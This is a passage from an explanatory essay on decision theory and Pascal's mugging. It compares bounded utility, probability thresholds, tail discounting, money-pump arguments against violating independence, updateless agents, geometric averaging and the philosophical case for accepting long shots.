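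If a theory is not timid, a large enough payoff justifies any small fall in probability. A chain of such exchanges leads from certainty down to any positive probability. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect in the chain is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Each policy has a probability of leading to each outcome, so this result applies to policies too. Intransitive preferences are a poor fit for UDT, because if preferences among policies form a cycle, none of those policies is best. For an agent who maximises expected utility, recklessness means that the utility of finite payoffs is unbounded, and timidity means that it is bounded.

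Suppose the dying person values x years at x/(x + 500), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If she can choose in advance how many exchanges to make, she makes six, for a 99.4% chance of a million years and an expected utility of about 0.9935. She refuses the seventh even if the devil offers more than ten million years, because it would lower her chance of success to 99.3%, and since no number of years is worth more than 1, her expected utility could not exceed about 0.9930.

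A limit on utility also affects choices at ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas compare two prospects that depend on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 years of happiness on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happiness on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 years of happiness is already close enough to the limit, the agent chooses the first prospect to avoid the extra second of misery.

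Her choices can also depend on events she cannot affect. Suppose each world's value is limited to 100, and she can either add 10 units for certain or take an even chance of adding 50. If the rest of history contributed nothing, the gamble is worth 25 and she takes it. If ancient Egypt and the rest of the past contributed 90, the gamble can add at most 10, so it is worth only 5 and she chooses the certain 10. If the limit applies to the total across worlds, her choice also depends on worlds she knows she doesn't inhabit.

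Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially hard to accept, because further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. But without such a limit, an agent who is safe from enormous promises is still vulnerable to threats like the one made by Yudkowsky's original mugger.

### Thresholds for one decision and for a whole policy

The alternative is to leave utility unlimited and ignore improbable outcomes. The philosopher Petra Kosonen calls this probability discounting in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The idea goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wrote in 1714 that very small probabilities should count as zero. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently. Its main attraction is that an agent can value every additional life in full and still refuse the mugger. Monton also lets the agent break ties by checking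 whether one option is at least as good as another whatever happens.

The simplest rule, which is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, fails if all the outcomes are that improbable. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, each payoff has a probability below the threshold, so the agent ignores them all. She could instead ignore outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the threshold, but Pruss points out that she would then need to know which ones to ignore.

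This difficulty is worse for an updateless agent. A world that takes 20 bits to describe starts with a weight of about one in a million, and the actual world surely takes far more. An updateless agent never raises these starting weights, so if she ignored every world with a weight below one in a million, she would ignore the one she lives in.

She can avoid this by grouping outcomes before applying the threshold, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests for payoffs close together. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more precise version, tail discounting. The agent orders a policy's payoffs from worst to best, sets aside a small probability at each end, and uses those extremes only to break ties. In Pruss's game, she still counts all the payoffs in the middle.

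Tail discounting is extremely timid near the probability threshold. It ranks a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold no higher than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. An agent who discounts this way also still takes long shots. If her threshold is 0.00001 and her utility is unbounded, she would give up any guaranteed finite payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently large one.

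The result also depends on whether she applies the threshold to each decision or to her whole policy. Suppose the threshold is 10^−6 and she will receive 1,000 independent offers, each of which costs $5 and has a 10^−8 chance of bringing her a benefit worth $1 billion. If she considers each offer separately, she ignores the benefit every time and refuses them all. If she evaluates the policy of accepting them all, the chance that at least one pays is about 10^−5, which is above the threshold, so she counts it.

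| Offers the policy accepts | Chance that at least one pays | Value with a simple threshold for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−8 | −$5 |
| 100 | Just under 10^−6 | −$500 |
| 101 | 1.01 × 10^−6 | About $505 |
| 1,000 | About 10^−5 | About $5,000 |

The 101st offer is no different from the others, but including it turns a loss into a gain. Tail discounting removes this jump by having the agent ignore the first 10^−6 of the chance of winning. A policy is then worthwhile only if it accepts more than about 200 offers.

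*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* also evaluates small probabilities over a lifetime. In its example, a person accepts one offer per second for 60 years, each with a 10^−21 probability of success. After about 1.9 billion offers, the probability that none has succeeded is still 0.999999999998. The post gives this as a reason to doubt that accepting the offers is beneficial.

Small chances add up in this way only if they are independent. If all 1,000 offers depend on whether magic exists, and its probability is 10^−8, then accepting all of them still gives only a 10^−8 chance of success. Many Pascal's muggings may share a dependence like this. But if the offers are independent, an updateless agent may have to count many more offers than she will receive. If a billion copies of her each receive one such offer and follow the same policy, the chance that at least one pays is about 99.995%,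 so the threshold no longer lets her ignore the offers.

### Money pumps and the independence axiom

One objection to ignoring small probabilities is that somebody could exploit people who do so with a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) argues that each axiom of expected utility theory can be defended with a money-pump argument. The most relevant axiom here is independence, which says that an agent who prefers A to B should also prefer a chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise, whatever C is. Kosonen considers a money pump based on this axiom a difficult challenge for probability discounting.

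Suppose, for illustration, that an agent values money in proportion to its amount and ignores probabilities below 10^−6. Option A is a one-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion, and option B is $100,000 for certain. She prefers A, which has an expected value of $1 million. But if she will receive her choice only with probability 1/10,000, and nothing otherwise, A's chance of yielding $1 billion falls to 10^−7 and she ignores it. She then prefers B, which is worth $10 in expectation.

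1. She holds a ticket that gives her A if she wins a one-in-10,000 draw. Somebody offers to replace A with B for $1, and she accepts.
2. If she wins the draw, she is about to receive $100,000. The chance of $1 billion is now one in 1,000, so she pays another $1 to exchange B for A.

If she wins the draw, she has paid $2 for what she already had. If she loses, she has paid $1 for nothing.

An agent who chooses a policy can avoid this. Before the draw, she values keeping A at $0, exchanging A for B and then exchanging back at about −$1, and exchanging once and keeping B at $9. She therefore pays $1 and keeps B if she wins the draw.

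The drawback is that she takes $100,000 over a gamble with an expected value of $1 million. The gamble's one-in-1,000 chance is far above her threshold, but she ignores it because it was below the threshold before the draw. An updateless agent who applies the threshold to her prior may often make such choices, since most situations people face were extremely improbable before they made any observations.

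Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if she always follows her plans and bases each later choice only on what can still happen. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that she can violate independence without being exploited if she drops the second requirement, as resolute choosers and updateless agents do. A threshold also violates continuity, which *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* lists as a separate premise. Continuity forbids abrupt changes in choice when the odds change slightly, such as the jump between 100 offers and 101.

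The 2026 post builds on a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. He wrote that every argument he knew for expected utility assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds once an observation rules them out. If so, the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to question utility theory.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied by citing Gustafsson's objection that a resolute chooser either acts against her preferences when the time comes or changes them, and that changing them does not defend the original ones. The post's author answered that the chooser's preferences can be about the whole course of events and so stay the same throughout. This answer works better for an updateless agent than for someone who made a resolution and now regrets it.

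Another commenter denied that UDT violates independence. In Dai's formula, an updateless agent maximises expected utility when she chooses a policy, even though her individual actions may seem to violate independence. Dai commented that UDT came partly from asking what happens without independence. He added that, as far as he knew, how to handle mathematical uncertainty correctly was still an open problem.

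Both sides can be partly right, because Dai's formula treats M's probabilities differently from the weights on worlds. Suppose two worlds each have weight one half, and the agent caps their weighted total at 100. Adding 50 lives to one world raises the total by 25 if the other holds 80 lives, but adds nothing if the other holds 300. If the weights are probabilities, this violates independence. The agent's preferences still satisfy independence with respect to M's probabilities, because the formula takes an ordinary expectation over them.

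Updatelessness therefore weakens the money-pump argument, which relies on a later choice that conflicts with an earlier plan. It does not answer Benja Fallenstein's 2012 argument about a perfect reasoner who chooses once among complete plans. Fallenstein argued that if one possible result of an experiment would make a plan look better, and the other would make it look no worse, the reasoner should already find the plan more attractive. A UDT agent also chooses once among complete plans, so one that rejects independence still has to explain why this argument fails.

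### What geometric averaging does with a mugger

Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* offers a replacement for expected utility ("VNM" refers to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms). The agent has several utility functions, each scaled from 0 to 1, with weights that add up to 1. She calculates an option's expected utility under each function, raises it to the power of that function's weight, and multiplies the resulting numbers together.

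For example, suppose she has one concert ticket and two friends who want it, and gives each friend's enjoyment a weight of one half. Giving the ticket to either friend scores √(1 × 0) = 0. Tossing a coin for it scores √(½ × ½) = ½, so she prefers the coin toss to giving either friend the ticket outright. An agent who satisfies independence never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. With a single utility function, Garrabrant's method gives the same answers as expected utility.

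A mugger cannot get this agent to pay just by naming ever larger numbers, because each of her utility functions has a maximum. But he may succeed if one of those functions has a very low expected utility without his offer. Suppose 1% of the weight belongs to a function that values only enormous populations, and its expected utility is 10^−20. The mugger's offer doubles this by adding another 10^−20, while his fee lowers the expected utility of her ordinary concerns by one part in 10,000. Paying multiplies her score by 0.9999^0.99 × 2^0.01, or about 1.007, so she pays. If the population function's expected utility were already 0.01, his offer would hardly change it and she would refuse.

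She could instead take a geometric average across possible worlds, like a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth. If she has $100,000 and gives the mugger a probability of 10^−20, she should pay a $5 fee only if the number of dollars he promises has more than about two quadrillion digits. That rules out most offers, but not an offer of 3↑↑↑3 dollars, which is far larger. Threats are more dangerous, because a single possible world worth zero makes the average zero. She would give up almost everything to remove a 10^−20 chance of such a world, and if she could not remove every such chance, all her policies would tie at zero.

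### The case for accepting long shots

Some philosophers think that avoiding these choices creates worse problems than accepting them. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defends preferring a tiny probability of a sufficiently large amount of moral value to a guaranteed modest amount. He argues that anyone who rejects this view must refuse attractive trade-offs like the devil's, and must either rank pairs of lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. He also argues that her rankings must depend on remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt, and that she must often reject a ranking she already knows she would accept if she learned more.

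Most of these problems are at least as serious for an updateless agent. Limiting the utility of each world makes her choices depend on ancient Egypt, and limiting the total across worlds makes them depend on worlds that do not exist as well. But the argument from what she would prefer if she learned more has less force against her, because she already declines to follow an updateful agent's preference after losing Omega's toss. Russell and Zachary Goodsell have objected to the argument about Egypt, and Wilkinson defends its premises in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

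Beckstead and Thomas also suggest that the intuition against long shots might be wrong about cases with stipulated probabilities. People find enormous payoffs hard to imagine, and in real life they would suspect a trick or a hallucination.

But recklessness has its own problems. An agent who prefers a tiny chance of some finite payoff to a guaranteed payoff should prefer the same chance of an infinite payoff even more. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that, under weak assumptions, any positive probability of an infinite payoff is better for her than any guaranteed finite payoff. They also argue that an agent who is unsure whether value has a limit, and who maximises expected utility across theories of value, will be reckless if she has any credence in a reckless theory.

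*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to this dilemma by treating decision theory as a tool people can set aside when values are huge. That is reasonable advice for someone facing a mugger, but Dai's algorithm must return an output for every input, so its designer would need to specify when it should stop calculating and what to do instead.

Wilkinson's argument also doesn't give an updateless agent a complete ranking of policies. It implies that she should prefer a tiny chance of a sufficiently large payoff to a modest guarantee, but it doesn't determine which policy is better when the sums for paying and refusing both diverge.
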